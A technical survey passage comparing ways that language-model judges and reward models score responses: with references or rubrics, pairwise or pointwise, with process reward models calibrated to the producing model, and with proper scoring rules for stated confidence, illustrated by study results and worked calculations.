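Weak judges gained the most from references. Mistral 7B improved from 61.2% to 69.6% and Llama 3 8B from 72.3% to 77.5%, while Llama 3.1 70B improved only from 85.6% to 85.9%. One mid-sized judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, did slightly better without a reference (83.3%) than with one (82.4%). GPT-4o gained less than one point from references it had written itself.

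Stronger judges benefited more when people had corrected the references. The researchers tried this on a deliberately difficult set of comparisons:

| Judge | No reference | GPT-4o reference | Human-edited reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 86.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 86.7% | 88.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 71.0% | 79.9% | 81.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.3% | 82.8% | 84.6% |

Human editing added 1.6 to 1.9 points for every judge. The effect was much larger on the finance questions, where the judges often had no other way to find the answer.

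Shi and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B to imitate DeepSeek-V3's 60,000 references. The resulting model wrote five new responses to each prompt and judged all ten possible pairs itself, with access to the reference. The best and worst of the five became a training pair for Direct Preference Optimization, which makes the preferred response more likely. They repeated the procedure with a version of Qwen 2.5 7B. The two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, use a strong language model to compare the trained model's answers with GPT-4's, and higher scores are better.

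| Training | Llama: AlpacaEval | Llama: Arena-Hard | Qwen: AlpacaEval | Qwen: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Imitation, then ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Imitation, then BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Imitation, then self-judging without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Imitation, then self-judging with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
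| Imitation, then the reward model ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Llama scored 73.1 on AlpacaEval, 48 points above the starting model, but most of that gain came from imitation and from self-judging without references. Showing the references to the judge added 5.6 points on AlpacaEval and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. Qwen's gain of 2.3 points on Arena-Hard is within the margin of error. The references helped most with coding and mathematics, where a response is more often simply right or wrong.

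ROUGE, which counts shared words, and BERTScore, which compares meanings, used the same references but produced much weaker models. How the judge used the reference therefore mattered at least as much as having one.

ArmoRM receives only the prompt and the response, yet for Llama it did as well as the judge with references, so these results don't show that a good text-only reward model is missing something essential on ordinary requests. Developers can, however, use 60,000 cheap references in place of the large collection of preference labels they would need to train such a model. Since language models graded both benchmarks, the scores also reflect those models' preferences, which may differ from what users want.

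### One reference and many good answers

References can mislead a judge because a good response may look nothing like the reference. A couple who ask for a wedding speech would be happy with many different speeches, and a judge that favors resemblance to one of them will underrate the others. The instructions that worked best for Shi and colleagues tell the judge to discourage content "beyond what is present in the Reference Output," so a response that adds a useful warning could lose to one that leaves it out. A factual reference can also cause this problem if it is incomplete. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026), one reference listed only one of two properties, so the judge marked as wrong every response that named both.

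*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* concludes that a reference helps when it specifies the only acceptable answer and harms when it is one of many acceptable outputs. The evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence for help. On 310 summaries, a judge that received a reference summary flagged more correct sentences as errors, but the increase was within the range of chance under one scoring method and only just outside it under another. With Shi and colleagues' prompts, references raised agreement with human choices between summaries from 71.0% to 74.5%, but those judges were choosing the better summary rather than looking for errors. A reference summary may help a judge identify what matters in an article and still lead it to flag a true sentence that the reference omits.

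A judge can also use a reference without requiring similar wording. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, has three language models grade each essay against a reference solution and takes the median of their scores. It uses language models because two adequate legal analyses can share few words. To check the scale, the same models also grade the reference solution, the solution to a different case and an answer that only repeats the facts.

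Another reply is to provide several references. The human graders in *Judging the Judges* (2024) received a set of accepted answers and counted a response as correct if it meant the same as any of them. They allowed extra details that were true, so "December 20, in Paris" passed when the question asked only for the date. This works for short factual questions, but a task like writing a wedding speech has too many good answers to list. Shi and colleagues had judges decide several times, each time with a reference from a different model, and took the majority vote. Average agreement on four of the datasets rose only from 78.2% to 78.9%. Two prompts that showed three references at once did worse than a single reference, at 76.2% and 74.8%, although their instructions also differed.

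*RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead adapts the reference to each response, so that the judge doesn't penalize a response for taking a different approach. But a model has to write the adapted reference, and if it doesn't know the answer, it may leave the response's mistake in. GPT-4o's results with its own wrong answers show how much harm that can do.

Facts and rubrics avoid the problem because they don't supply a model answer. A judge that knows when the bride and groom met can catch a wrong date in any wedding speech. A rubric can require the speech to mention both families and last under five minutes, and leave everything else open. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), which tests whether audio models make things up, found that a rubric specific to each question improved its judge's agreement with people more than any other change tested. Agreement also depended on the rubric's wording,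 with kappa ranging from 0.72 to 0.80 across three versions.

But a rubric leaves the judge to decide whether the response meets each criterion, and different judges often misjudge the same criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that a specialized judge made on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. Three general language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote among such judges would therefore leave many of the errors uncorrected. The rubric's author also has to anticipate what a good response might contain. If a speech succeeds because of a joke, the joke earns no points unless a criterion covers it.

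## The view that quality can only be judged by comparison

On a third view, a response is good or bad only relative to other responses to the same prompt, so the judge needs to see at least two of them. For example, someone who hears a funny wedding speech after a dull one can say which is better without a rubric.

People also seem to find comparing easier than grading. A rater who grades cover letters out of 10 has to decide what a 7 means and apply that standard to hundreds of letters. Another rater may use the scale differently, but choosing the better of two letters requires no scale. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *J1* that preference rankings are much easier to collect than grades for single responses. Language models have trouble with scales too, and their ratings of ordinary chatbot responses bunch near the top.

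A second response also shows what was achievable. A limerick about photosynthesis that gets the biology right but rhymes badly may look like a fair attempt at a hard task until the judge sees another that gets the biology right and rhymes well.

Some training methods need only relative scores anyway. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, the policy writes several responses to one prompt, and the algorithm converts each reward $r_i$ into an *advantage*,

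$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Suppose a judge gives four responses 7, 5, 5 and 3. The advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A stricter judge that gave 4, 2, 2 and 0 would produce the same advantages. So would a judge that gave no grades and only compared the responses, if the best one won every comparison, the middle two tied with each other and the worst one always lost. Their win rates would be 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

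### Preferences that run in a circle

A pairwise judge can also represent preferences that a single score can't. Suppose 15 people rank three slogans for a bakery. Four rank them A > B > C, four rank them B > C > A, and four rank them C > A > B. The other three each hold one of the three remaining orders. Nine of the 15 then prefer A to B, nine prefer B to C, and nine prefer C to A. Each of these preferences has a probability of 0.6, and together they form a cycle even though every person's ranking is consistent.

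In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores equals the log-odds that people prefer the first item. Here the log-odds are $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$ for each pair, so the three differences would have to add up to about 1.22. But for any scores at all,

$$\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) + \big(r(B) - r(C)\big) + \big(r(C) - r(A)\big) = 0.$$

A larger network or more data can't change this. A pairwise judge avoids the problem because it returns a separate probability for each pair, so it can return 0.6 for all three.

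A scalar reward model is only slightly less accurate in this example. The best it can do is give all three slogans the same score and predict 0.5 for every pair, which gives an average loss of 0.693, compared with 0.673 for a judge that predicts 0.6. Cycles among people with consistent rankings can't be much stronger than this, because each person can agree with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so the three probabilities can't average more than 2/3. Even at that limit, the better judge's loss is 0.637.

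Language-model judges produce cycles as well. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues found that a judge preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C in 10.8% of samples with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 7.6% with a 70-billion-parameter one. Many of these may be mistakes rather than real preferences, since the stronger model produced fewer, and deciding all three comparisons by coin flip would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

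A real cycle also leaves training with no best response to reinforce. If each slogan's reward is its average win rate, all three get 0.5, and best-of-N selection has no basis for choosing among them. A scalar reward model would also score them equally. The pairwise judge predicts people's choices better, but that advantage disappears when a developer averages its verdicts into rewards.

### From verdicts to rewards

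*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to turn comparisons into a reward for each of the $n$ responses that a policy writes to a prompt. The first compares every pair in both orders and sets each response's reward to its average score over all its comparisons. This takes $n(n-1)$ comparisons, or 56 for eight responses. The second picks one response at random as a *pivot* and compares each of the others with it, also in both orders. This takes $2(n-1)$ comparisons, or 14 for eight responses. A pointwise judge needs only eight readings. For a training step with 32 prompts, the totals would be 1,792 comparisons for all pairs, 448 with a pivot and 256 pointwise readings. Each comparison also requires reading two responses instead of one.

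Using a pivot saves time but loses information. If the pivot is the worst of the eight responses, the other seven may all beat it, and the verdicts then don't show which of the seven is best. Aggarwal and colleagues partly avoid this by having the judge score both responses from 0 to 10 instead of only naming a winner.

They tested these methods on requests with no single correct answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 prompts that people had sent to a chatbot, used the same model as the judge, and changed only how many responses the judge saw together. The table gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval and the scores on two parts of Arena-Hard.

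| Judge used in training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard: hard prompts | Arena-Hard: creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no training) | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Pointwise | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Pairwise with a pivot | 41.0 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| Pairwise, all pairs | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| Three responses at a time | 42.0 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

Comparing all pairs did better than pointwise scoring on all three measures, but only the difference on hard prompts was clearly larger than the margin of error. Judging three responses at a time gave the best result on hard prompts and did slightly worse than all pairs elsewhere.

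The experiment doesn't show that comparison itself caused the improvement. With all pairs, each response's reward is an average over 14 comparisons, while the pointwise reward comes from a single reading. Averaging reduces random error whether the judge sees one response or two, so a fairer test would also let the pointwise judge score each response many times. The pivot method, which makes fewer comparisons, improved only slightly on pointwise scoring, and on AlpacaEval without the length adjustment it did worse (42.8 against 46.2). The benchmarks also compare responses, which may favor a policy trained with a judge that does the same.

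Aggarwal and colleagues don't recommend comparison for everything. In their mathematics experiments, where an answer is either right or wrong, they used pointwise judges.

### Comparisons that magnify style

When two responses are side by side, the most noticeable difference between them may have little to do with quality. In 2024, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested this with two sets of response pairs that people had already judged. One set contained ordinary chatbot responses from MT-Bench. In the other, LLMBar-Adversarial, one response followed the instruction and the other looked impressive but didn't. The share of verdicts that matched the human ones was as follows:

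| Judge | Ordinary pairs: pointwise | Ordinary pairs: pairwise | Adversarial pairs: pointwise | Adversarial pairs: pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Pairwise judging was better on ordinary pairs and worse on adversarial ones. The strongest judge lost only about two points on the adversarial pairs, so the weakness may matter less for current models. The advantage on ordinary pairs may be partly due to the scoring. The pointwise judges rated those pairs in whole numbers, which often tie. For the adversarial pairs, the researchers used a finer score based on the probability of each rating.

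Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations for 100 wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse response but still chose it. This led them to a hybrid method, PREPAIR, in which the judge first assesses each response separately and then compares the two using both assessments. On adversarial pairs, it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%, but GPT-4o gained only 0.3 points. On ordinary pairs it made little difference, except that GPT-4o mini lost about three points. The separate assessments take extra time, but the judge can reuse a response's assessment when comparing that response with several others.

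Tripathi and colleagues measured how often style alone changes a verdict. They recorded which of two MT-Bench responses a judge preferred and had a language model rewrite the losing one to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. Then they asked the judge again. Across four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the rewriting reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts but only about 9% of the preferences implied by separate ratings on a seven-point scale. The results were almost the same for all three styles. The pairwise judges saw each pair in both orders, so order can't explain the difference.

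A judge that gives most responses the same rating would also rarely change its verdict, even after a real improvement. Tripathi and colleagues tested for this with 400 prompts, each containing three formatting instructions that a program could check. One prompt asked for an explanation of how to pay taxes in exactly three paragraphs, with certain keywords and some bullet points. When one response broke some of the instructions and neither had been restyled, pairwise comparisons and separate ratings both usually identified the better response. When the researchers made the worse response more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if that response broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of the separate ratings hardly changed. The separate ratings therefore reflected differences in quality and were little affected by style.

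In another test on these prompts, both responses followed every instruction and differed only in style. The separate ratings tied in 85% to 93% of cases. The pairwise judges could also declare a tie, but did so in only 2% to 7%.

This matters for public rankings of language models, many of which rely on pairwise comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues ranked six models, made the answers of the bottom three more assertive, and recalculated the ranking. Those three models rose considerably when the judge compared answers, but much less when it rated each answer separately.

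Whether such features are irrelevant depends on the task. An assertive tone doesn't make up for a missing paragraph, but someone who asks for advice about a difficult colleague may reasonably prefer a warmer answer. On open-ended prompts, some of the reversed verdicts could reflect a real improvement for the reader.

### Winners without a gap

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) argues that pairwise judges pick winners even when their own ratings of the two responses are almost equal. The study used 29 tasks, each with one response from GPT-4o mini and one from GPT-4o. Two judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compared each pair 50 times and also rated each response 50 times on a ten-point scale. The two responses' mean ratings differed by an average of only 0.19 points when GPT-4o mini was the judge and 0.36 when GPT-4.1 mini was, but both judges still regularly picked a winner. On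 average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a task differed from its most common verdict on that task, and on eight of the 29 tasks more than 20% did.

The winners weren't necessarily arbitrary, because the comparisons may have picked up small differences that a single rating would usually miss. The responses averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left little room on the scale for one to score higher than the other. On 14 of the tasks, only 2.9% of verdicts differed from the most common one, far fewer than chance would produce. Repeated ratings of one response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so with 50 ratings of each response, the standard error of the gap between them is about 0.12. A gap of 0.36 is three times that. Yagubyan's statistical test found no overall difference between the two models, but one model could be better at some tasks and the other at the rest.

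A judge's verdicts can also be consistent because the judge is biased. GPT-4o mini favored the response labeled A on 21 of the 29 tasks, which Yagubyan interprets as *position bias*, a tendency to favor a response because of where it appears. But GPT-4o mini had also written those responses, and he acknowledges that it may have favored them for that reason. The study is small, and both judges come from OpenAI.

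Repeating the comparison reduces random error. A single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts about 87% of the time, and a majority of 11 matched it about 95% of the time. Getting 11 verdicts on each of the 28 pairs among eight responses to one prompt would take 308 comparisons.

### Judging in both orders

Position bias can be large. When Whitehouse and colleagues showed pairs from JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had not been trained as a judge, it chose correctly 67.4% of the time in one order and 42.3% in the other. The usual remedy is to present each pair in both orders and average the results, or to count only the verdicts that agree. This cancels a preference for the first response, but it doubles the computation and leaves the judge unchanged.

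J1 trains the judge to be consistent. Whitehouse and colleagues built 22,000 pairs of responses in which they could assume which one was better. For mathematics problems, the worse response had a wrong final answer. For ordinary requests, a language model altered the request slightly and answered the altered version, so the worse response didn't quite fit the original. The judge wrote out its reasoning and then its verdict, and reinforcement learning rewarded correct verdicts. In one version, the judge saw each pair in both orders during training and earned a reward only if it was right in both.

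They also trained a pointwise version on the same pairs. This judge scored each response from 0 to 10 and earned a reward if the better response of a pair got the higher score. It can't have position bias between responses, but it can give both the same score. The table shows the results on PPE Correctness, a set of response pairs for questions with checkable answers. "Strictly correct" means that a pairwise judge picked the better response in both orders or that a pointwise judge scored it higher. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the accuracy if a developer shows a pairwise judge each pair in one random order or breaks a pointwise judge's ties with a coin flip.

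| Judge | Strictly correct | Changed verdicts or ties | Accuracy with chance deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, pairwise | 30.2% | 44.1% | 54.4% |
| J1 8B, pairwise, both orders in training | 39.1% | 36.8% | 58.8% |
| J1 8B, pairwise, consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.3% |
| J1 8B, pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% |
| J1 70B, pairwise, both orders in training | 61.2% | 21.9% | 72.6% |
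| J1 70B, pointwise | 65.0% | 13.7% | 71.9% |

The consistency reward led to fewer changed verdicts, but the pointwise judge still did better on the strict measure. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that pointwise judging is an effective way to reduce position bias. But the strict measure requires a pairwise judge to be right twice and a pointwise judge only once. When chance decided the unclear cases, the two kinds of judge were almost equally accurate at both sizes, so seeing the rival response gave the J1 judges no clear advantage on these questions. The questions have checkable answers, though, and comparison should help most on questions that don't.

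The pointwise judge also uses less compute. It typically wrote 300 to 400 tokens of reasoning per response, compared with about 500 per comparison, and it doesn't need to read every pair.

### A shared standard without a rival

When a judge compares two responses, it applies the same standard to both. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, try to keep this benefit in a pointwise judge. Their 4-billion-parameter model first reads only the prompt and writes a list of criteria. It then scores each response separately against that list, in half-point steps from 0 to 10. For eight responses, the judge writes one list and eight assessments instead of 56 comparisons.

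They first tested the idea on a larger model, Qwen3-Max, without training it. It graded responses with no explicit criteria, with new criteria for each response, or with one list for all the responses to a prompt:

| Benchmark | Responses per prompt | No explicit criteria | New criteria for each response | One shared list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2 | 90.0% | 90.3% | 90.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 4 | 76.7% | 78.8% | 79.8% |
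| RM-Bench | 6 | 79.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |

The advantage of a shared list over separate ones grew from 0.3 to 1.5 points as the number of responses increased. The benchmarks also differ in content and difficulty, which may partly explain the increase.

CE-RM still learns from comparisons. In each training example, people or models have marked one of two responses as better. The judge writes several lists of criteria and scores each response twice under each list. Suppose that under one list it gives the better response 8 and 7 and the worse one 7.5 and 6. The better response scores higher in three of the four possible matchups, so the list earns a reward of 0.75. The assessment that gave 8 wins both of its matchups and earns 1, and the one that gave 7 wins one and earns 0.5. About 5,700 pairs were enough to train the judge this way, and nobody had to grade a response on a scale.

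When CE-RM scored each response once, a much larger pairwise judge scored highest on all four benchmarks where Hu and colleagues also report results for pairwise judges. When CE-RM scored each response four times and averaged the results, it beat the pairwise judges on three of the four, although they were run only once.

Hu and colleagues also used CE-RM to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO, sampling eight responses per prompt. The policy's score on the original Arena-Hard rose from 66.5 to 77.6. It reached 74.7 with a larger pointwise judge and 72.1 with a version of their own judge that wrote new criteria for each response. They argue that pairwise judges suit this kind of training poorly because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. But the experiment included no pairwise judge, so it doesn't show whether the extra comparisons would have produced a better policy.

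Like any rubric, the shared list can miss an unexpected strength such as a good joke, so CE-RM lets the judge adjust a score for qualities the list doesn't cover. The judge makes that adjustment one response at a time, so it can't take into account whether the other responses were funnier.

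## The view that the judge must take account of the producing model

On a fourth view, the judge sometimes needs to know something about the producing model, which anonymous marking hides, because the same response can be better from one model than from another. An unfinished solution is worth more if the model that wrote it can finish it. A statement such as "I am 70% sure" can be accurate when one model makes it and false when another does.

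### What half a solution is worth

Developers often read a process reward model's score for a partial solution as the probability that it will lead to a correct final answer. Suppose a strong model and a weak model have written the same first three lines of an answer to a geometry problem. From there, the strong model reaches the correct answer 90% of the time and the weak one 20%. A judge that is given only the problem and the three lines has to produce the same score in both cases. If half of its training examples came from each model, it minimizes its squared error with a score of 0.55, which is wrong for both. More training data wouldn't help, because the judge's input doesn't include which model wrote the lines.

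The error matters when a developer uses the score to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. To get at least one correct solution with probability $C$, the developer needs

$$1-(1-p)^N \ge C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad N \ge \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For a 95% chance of a correct solution with $p = 0.55$, the formula gives 3.75, so the developer samples four solutions. The strong model needs two, but the weak model needs 14 and has only a 59% chance of producing a correct solution with four.

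In *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), Park, Greenewald and colleagues measured how large such errors are. They write that the probability of success depends on factors such as the choice of model and inference method, "which are not input into the PRM" (the process reward model). They had six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters solve problems from MATH500 and 60 harder problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and then had each model continue its own partial solutions eight times. The share of continuations that ended in a correct answer estimated the true success probability, which the researchers compared with the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading small process reward model. The table gives each model's accuracy with one attempt and the judge's calibration error before and after a correction.

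| Producing model | MATH500: accuracy | Error before | Error after | AIME: accuracy | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.6% | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.4% | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.6% | 0.237 | 0.152 | 2.7% | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 69.7% | 0.155 | 0.141 | 9.3% | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.9% | 0.098 | 0.086 | 8.9% | 0.355 | 0.098 |
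| R1-Llama 8B | 67.3% | 0.131 | 0.091 | 7.8% | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 75.6% | 0.110 | 0.086 | 14.1% | 0.508 | 0.069 |

The scores were mostly too high. Overestimates accounted for 71% to 92% of the squared error on MATH500 and more than 96% on AIME. On MATH500, the error was largest for the two weakest models, as expected if the judge has no information about which model produced a response. But on AIME the weakest model had the smallest error and the most accurate one had the largest, which that lack of information can't explain. The judge probably also fails to detect mistakes in solutions to hard problems, especially when a capable model writes a convincing wrong solution.

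The correction starts from 500 training problems, for which the researchers again estimate success probabilities from a model's own continuations. They then fine-tune the judge to return three numbers instead of one, estimates of the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the success probability. For the percentile $\beta$, the loss for a prediction $\hat r$ when the true probability is $p$ is

$$\beta \max(0,\, p-\hat r) + (1-\beta)\max(0,\, \hat r-p).$$

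With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so the judge learns to give a cautious score that the true probability should exceed about 90% of the time. The producing model's identity is still not an input, and it affects the scores only through the continuations in the fine-tuning data.

Park and colleagues used the cautious score to choose the number of samples, with a limit of 64 and a target of 99%. The judge sets this number from the question alone, before any solution exists, so it can't infer the producing model from the writing. Without the correction, it set an average of about one sample per MATH500 question for all six models. Llama 3.2 1B then solved 22.8% of the problems, compared with 47.6% when it always wrote 64 solutions. With the correction, the judge set about 41 samples per question for this model, which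 solved 46.2%, and about 15 for Qwen 2.5 7B, which solved 83.7% (85.4% with 64). On AIME, the corrected judge set nearly the full 64 almost every time, so it reduced sampling little.

Park and colleagues point out that best-of-N selection doesn't need calibrated scores, because it uses only their order. But a judge without information about which model wrote a response can get the order wrong too. Suppose the geometry problem also has a longer, routine method, which the strong model finishes 70% of the time and the weak one 50%. The judge gives the routine opening the average, 0.60, and so ranks it above the opening that scored 0.55, which is right for the weak model but wrong for the strong one.

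### When the author changes after training

A process reward model often learns from one model's continuations and then scores another's. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the resulting error into two parts. Let $r$ be the judge's score for a partial solution, $q_1$ the success probability of the model that supplied the training data, and $q_2$ that of the model now in use. Then

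$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2).$$

The first part is the judge's own error, and the second comes from the change of model. In the geometry example, if the training data came from the strong model and the judge returns 0.85, its score is 0.65 too high for the weak model. This is the sum of the judge's own error (−0.05) and the mismatch (0.70). Better training on the same data would remove the judge's own error but make the score slightly less accurate for the weak model.

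Qiao and colleagues looked for the mismatch in problems that combine images and text. They used a judge with 8 billion parameters to score partial solutions, and a model with 2 billion parameters tried to finish each one 16 times. The scores were too high on average, both on geometry problems like those in the judge's training data and on an unfamiliar set called MathVision, where the bias was larger. The geometry problems are better evidence for a mismatch, because the judge's own error also grows on MathVision.

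Their remedy gives the judge several scoring heads, small output layers whose scores can differ. A separate network weights the heads by their predicted reliability. The method then shifts weight towards the lower scores by multiplying each head's weight by $e^{-r/\beta}$, where $r$ is now that head's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shift. If two equally weighted heads return 0.8 and 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.4, the weights become about 0.27 and 0.73, and the final score drops from 0.60 to 0.51.

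On four benchmarks, the average calibration error fell from 0.257 with a standard process reward model to 0.186. Best-of-16 accuracy rose from 55.0% to 56.5%, and about half of that gain disappeared when the researchers left out the shift towards lower scores. But the shift does not depend on which model will finish the solution. If that model is stronger than the one that supplied the training data, the mismatch is negative, and lowering the score increases the error.

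### Correct steps and promising steps

The judgment may depend on the producing model because the judge is being asked the wrong question. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that a process reward model should assess whether a step is correct, not estimate whether the solution will succeed, which is the job of a value function. Whether a step is correct is already settled when the judge reads it. For example, the line "12 × 13 = 166" is wrong whichever model wrote it.

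In practice, many developers mix the two because human labels for individual steps are expensive. They have a language model continue from each step several times and label the step from the results. Under one common rule, a step counts as correct if any of eight continuations reaches the right answer. Suppose a step is correct but the model reaches the right answer from it only 20% of the time. All eight continuations fail with probability $0.8^8$, so the rule labels the step as wrong 17% of the time. If a step is wrong but the model still reaches the right answer 10% of the time, the rule labels the step as correct with probability $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%. A label meant to describe the step therefore depends on the model that continued it.

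The Qwen team trained judges on labels from three sources. The team labeled the same 860,000 solutions once using continuations and once using a language-model judge, and took human labels from an existing dataset. They then tested whether each judge could find the first error in a solution and whether it could pick a correct answer from eight. They scored the first test by F1, the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on solutions with an error and on solutions without one.

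| Source of the step labels | Solutions | Finding the first error (F1) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were by far the best for finding errors, even with less than a third of the data. The order reverses for best-of-8 selection, but the differences are small, and a simple majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2%, better than all three judges. Zhang and colleagues partly blame the selection test, which credits a correct answer even when the reasoning behind it is flawed.

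Their argument holds for a judge meant to find mistakes, but it doesn't help a developer decide how many solutions to sample or which partial solution to continue. A line that only restates the problem is correct but gets the model no closer to an answer, and whether a difficult method is a good choice depends on which model has to carry it out.

### Giving the judge a track record

A judge that needs to predict success could receive evidence of what the producing model can do. *V0* (2026) describes a value function that takes a new question and a list of questions the model has attempted, with its result on each, and returns the probability that the model will succeed on the new one. For a new geometry problem, that probability should be high if the model solved nine of ten similar problems and low if it solved two.

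An ordinary value function has to keep training as the policy changes, but with this method the developer only has to update the list of the model's past results. *V0.5* (2026) explains that one network turns each question into numbers that represent its meaning, and that TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from a table of examples, uses the past results to estimate the model's chance of success.

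The prediction comes before the model has written anything, so it measures how hard the question is for this model, not how good a response is. In reinforcement learning, it can be the baseline that the algorithm subtracts from the reward. Suppose a correct solution earns a reward of 1. If the expected success rate is 0.2 for the weak model and 0.9 for the strong one, the weak model gets an advantage of 0.8 and the strong model gets 0.1. The same text then has a much larger effect on the weak model's training, even though the judge rewarded both models equally. GRPO makes a similar adjustment by subtracting the average reward of a group of responses, but it has to sample those responses first.

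### "I am 70% sure"

Suppose two models each write, "The bridge opened in 1894, and I am 70% sure of that." Whether the year is right doesn't depend on which model wrote the sentence, but whether the stated confidence is accurate does. If the first model is right 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence, and the second only 40% of the time, the first is well calibrated and the second is overconfident.

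An admission of ignorance raises the same problem. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scoring scheme in which $k$ is 1 if the model knows the answer to a question and −1 if it doesn't. The value of $c$ is 1 if the response is correct, 0 if it is wrong and −1 if it amounts to "I don't know". The response scores 1 if $k \times c = 1$ and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" scores 1 only if the model that wrote it doesn't know the answer.

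Yang and colleagues estimate what a model knows from its behavior, since they can't observe its knowledge directly. They have the model answer a question several times, for instance ten, and count the answer as known if the share of correct answers reaches a threshold. The judge therefore needs both a reference answer and a sample of the model's other responses. The scheme also gives no credit for a lucky guess, because $k \times c$ is −1 when a model correctly answers a question it usually gets wrong.

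For stated probabilities, there is a way to reward honesty without estimating what the model knows. Suppose that an answer is correct with probability $p$ and the model states a confidence of $q$. The judge checks the answer and subtracts a penalty equal to the squared difference between $q$ and the result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

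which is smallest when $q = p$. With a true probability of 0.7, a model that says 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, and one that says 1 has an expected penalty of 0.30. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a *proper scoring rule*.

The plain difference between $q$ and the result doesn't have the property. Its expected value is

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q = p - (2p-1)q.$$

At $p = 0.7$ the expected penalty is $0.7 - 0.4q$, which is 0.42 if the model says 0.7 and 0.30 if it says 1. A model trained with this penalty does best by claiming certainty whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

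With the squared penalty, the judge can treat the two models in the bridge example the same way. Each loses 0.09 when it says "70%" and is right, and 0.49 when it is wrong. Over many questions, the accurate model loses an average of 0.21 and the overconfident one 0.33. The overconfident model could reduce its average loss to 0.24 by saying "40%" instead. Training can therefore favor honest confidence even though the judge gives the same score whenever the text and the result are the same. The judge needs to know whether each answer is correct, so this method replaces information about the producing model with a reference answer.

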